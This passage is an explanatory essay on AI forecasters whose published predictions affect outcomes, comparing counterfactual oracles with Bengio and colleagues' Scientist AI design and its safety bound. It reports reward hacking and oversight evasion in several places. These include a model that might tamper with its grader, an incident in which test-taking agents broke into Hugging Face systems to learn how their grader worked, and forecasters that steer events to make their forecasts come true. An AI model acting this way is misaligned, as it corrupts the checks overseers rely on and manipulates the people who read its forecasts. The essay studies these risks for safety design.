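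Wei Dai doubts that the design is safe. Training might produce a model that tries to reduce the number the grader computes instead of the actual gap between forecast and outcome. The two aims lead to the same behaviour until the model can tamper with the grader. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the grader is a physical system, so making it hard to hack is no easier than confining the AI.

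Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. Those agents could run code and had found a way onto the internet. A forecaster that only writes a number into sealed storage has far fewer ways to reach its grader.

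Another commenter asked what happens if several companies build such oracles and each uses its own random draw. When one oracle's forecast is hidden, people still read the others. Suppose ten newspapers each have a tenth of the single newspaper's influence. Each oracle then reports 19.4%, and the true chance of a run is 19.8%. These forecasts are more accurate than the single oracle's 15% because each oracle accounts for the effect of the other nine. But at a bank with several fixed points, all ten could correctly forecast a panic that they jointly cause. A shared draw that hides every forecast at once would prevent this if rival companies agreed to use it.

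### Training on a fixed record

Training on past events needs no hidden rounds. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that historical data don't determine whether the model will later predict the real world or one in which nobody reads its forecasts.

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, the predictor without goals introduced in the first section, Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor to estimate the probability that each claim is true, given a fixed dataset and a prior. They call training "consequence-invariant" if nothing in it rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its released predictions cause. This rules out rewards from live questions and choosing between versions by their live records, so developers may compare versions only on the fixed data.

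LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, illustrates the incentive it wants to remove in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup could predict accurately by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. The predictor can still estimate what its own forecasts would cause, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing a bank run. When asked for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 5%, it should answer 16.25%.

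Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry, in which training must treat future outcomes alike if the prior and the past don't distinguish them. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right makes itself true, so a forecaster could be perfectly accurate and still control where the number goes. It could hold the number near 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. A symmetric predictor can't do this, because it must give a move right from 3 the same probability as a move left from −3. It could still hold the number near zero, since that treats both sides alike. The requirement applies to the training process, not the finished predictor, whose errors may be lopsided.

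### Facts and reports

The dataset also has to separate facts from reports of what somebody said. It records direct measurements, the output of computer code and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a report with its source and date. In Lu and Bengio's example, it records a company's claim that its product is safe only as evidence that the company said so.

This could help when the recorded outcome differs from what happened. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoins, the dataset would contain both the company's filing, which disclosed a sale before the deadline, and the vote that resolved the question as "no". A predictor could then give a high probability to the sale and also to the "no" resolution.

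In theory, the design also handles selective settlement. A claim that something will happen by 2036 can settle early only as a yes. Bengio and colleagues' model includes variables for which statements ended up in the dataset, so an ideal predictor would account for this selection, but a real one would have to learn to do so from the data.

The predictor must also learn to distinguish "this is true" from "people say this", so training has to include the truth of each claim in the data among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor truth as an explanation because one fact can explain many separate reports, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and they set requirements for separating facts from reports without providing an algorithm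 that does it.

### What the safety bound says

Training that never rewards harm could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They imagine the predictor behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing the remaining answers raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They group randomly initialised predictors by performance on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

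The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that its two factors, C and R, are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement has an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

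The theorem holds even if errors are correlated, but the tiny probability depends on treating them as independent. If one blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors had it, the probability would be 1%. Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Tests could show that R is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small. Random networks hardly ever forecast as well as trained ones, so researchers would struggle to find enough with the relevant accuracy to sample.

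The bound offers little help with the newspaper's problem, because printing 5% instead of 20% takes only one moderate error, not thousands of coordinated ones. Protection against that error comes from the rule that training must never reward it.

### Leaving the choice of forecast to separate code

Bengio and colleagues call the software around the predictor the scaffold. The scaffold, not the predictor, selects which forecast to publish. It can query the predictor about what would happen after each possible forecast and look for a fixed point. For the first bank, it would find 20%. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, it would choose by explicit rules that people can audit. If the rule favored the least predicted harm, it would publish 10%.

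If there is no fixed point, the scaffold may print the forecast with the smallest remaining error. In the earlier lockdown example, this would lead to the worse outcome. A forecast just under 50% has the smallest error, about 30 points, but it doesn't trigger the lockdown, which leaves an 80% chance of overcrowded hospitals. Printing 50% would be off by 40 points but would trigger the lockdown and cut that chance to 10%.

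The guardrail might not block the forecast, because it compares publishing a forecast with staying silent, and silence wouldn't lead to a lockdown either. Bengio and colleagues say that situations in which silence is risky need separate analysis. The scaffold's rules therefore have to be well chosen, but people can read and change them more easily than a preference hidden inside a trained model.

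### Does the loop return with the next model?

Bengio and colleagues allow the results of released predictions to enter the dataset for a later training run. Whether this brings the incentive back depends on what developers do with those results.

Suppose the newspaper printed one model's forecast of 5% for many banks like the first, and 16.25% of them had runs. A successor that fits these records forecasts 16.25%, and later models approach the fixed point of 20%, as a single forecaster does when it keeps correcting itself. None of them gains from having influenced the outcomes. If the records also show what the newspaper printed, and the forecasts varied, a successor could learn how depositors react and forecast 20% straight away. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small cases where forecasts affect outcomes, so that the dataset includes them.

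The incentive returns if a company judges each model by its own live record and builds on the one that did best. Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of selection, but the formal requirement applies only within a single training run, so it wouldn't stop a company from selecting this way over years. Customers have the same effect when they switch to the forecaster with the best record. This selection pressure is probably weak over a few model generations because live records are so noisy, but it would increase if companies compared many models.

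### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Whoever compiles the dataset has considerable influence over the predictor. Bengio and colleagues assume that the dataset and prior are neutral, and do not analyze deliberate manipulation of the data. They think it is difficult to choose data that would make an honest predictor cause a particular harm. This is plausible for harms that need thousands of coordinated errors, but distorting a single forecast could be much easier. For example, if the dataset recorded "the bank is solvent" as a fact rather than as the bank's statement, the predictor would understate the chance of a run.

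The line between a fact and a report is unclear even when everyone is honest. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The paper generally treats scientific theories as things people have said, but designers may enter some scientific statements as facts. For forecasting questions, someone has to decide whether a resolver's ruling is a fact about the event or only a report of it. Treating it as a report is safer, given how often resolvers are wrong, but leaves the predictor with fewer certain outcomes to learn from.

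The safety argument also does not cover misuse, hostile prompts, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It applies to only one predictor at a time, so it too leaves open the problem of ten newspapers influencing each other's forecasts.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that no amount of data reveals causes unless the system acts or starts with causal assumptions. It predicts that laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead. One reader replied that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally come before effects. In the 2026 paper's design, the scaffold can run searches and other tools and pass the results to the predictor as evidence, which answers part of the objection. But for forecasts about untried actions, the predictor still needs someone to have run a relevant experiment.

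The proposal is also still theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. LawZero had raised about $35 million when Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, but training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions. In his summary, Wiblin reports that critics worry the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

### What each design gives up

| Design | Forecast for the first bank | True chance once printed | What the forecaster learns from |
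|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on every live question | as low as 5% | 16.25% | every outcome, soon after the event |
| Counterfactual oracle | 15% | 18.75% | outcomes of hidden questions only |
| Oracle that imagines the hidden rounds | 15%, if its model is right | 18.75% | no outcomes from real hidden rounds |
| Fixed dataset with a scaffold | 20%, if it has learned how depositors react | 20% | past events only, until the next training run |

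The last design could give readers the most accurate forecast, but it is the hardest for the predictor, which has to anticipate how people will react to something it may never have seen published. The predictor also gets no corrections between training runs, so a bias such as overestimating the chance of change would persist until the next run. The scaffold can still keep the predictor's information current by supplying new documents with each question.

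Developers could combine two of these designs by training on a fixed dataset and hiding a small random share of live forecasts, used only to compare versions. Bengio and colleagues allow only fixed data, but this design is consistent with the reason for their rule, because a forecast that nobody reads can't influence its event. It works only if people don't read the same version's forecasts on closely related questions. About 1,000 hidden questions would be enough to detect an improvement as large as the 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues achieved in 2026. At 500 questions a day, with 5% of them hidden, that would take 40 days.
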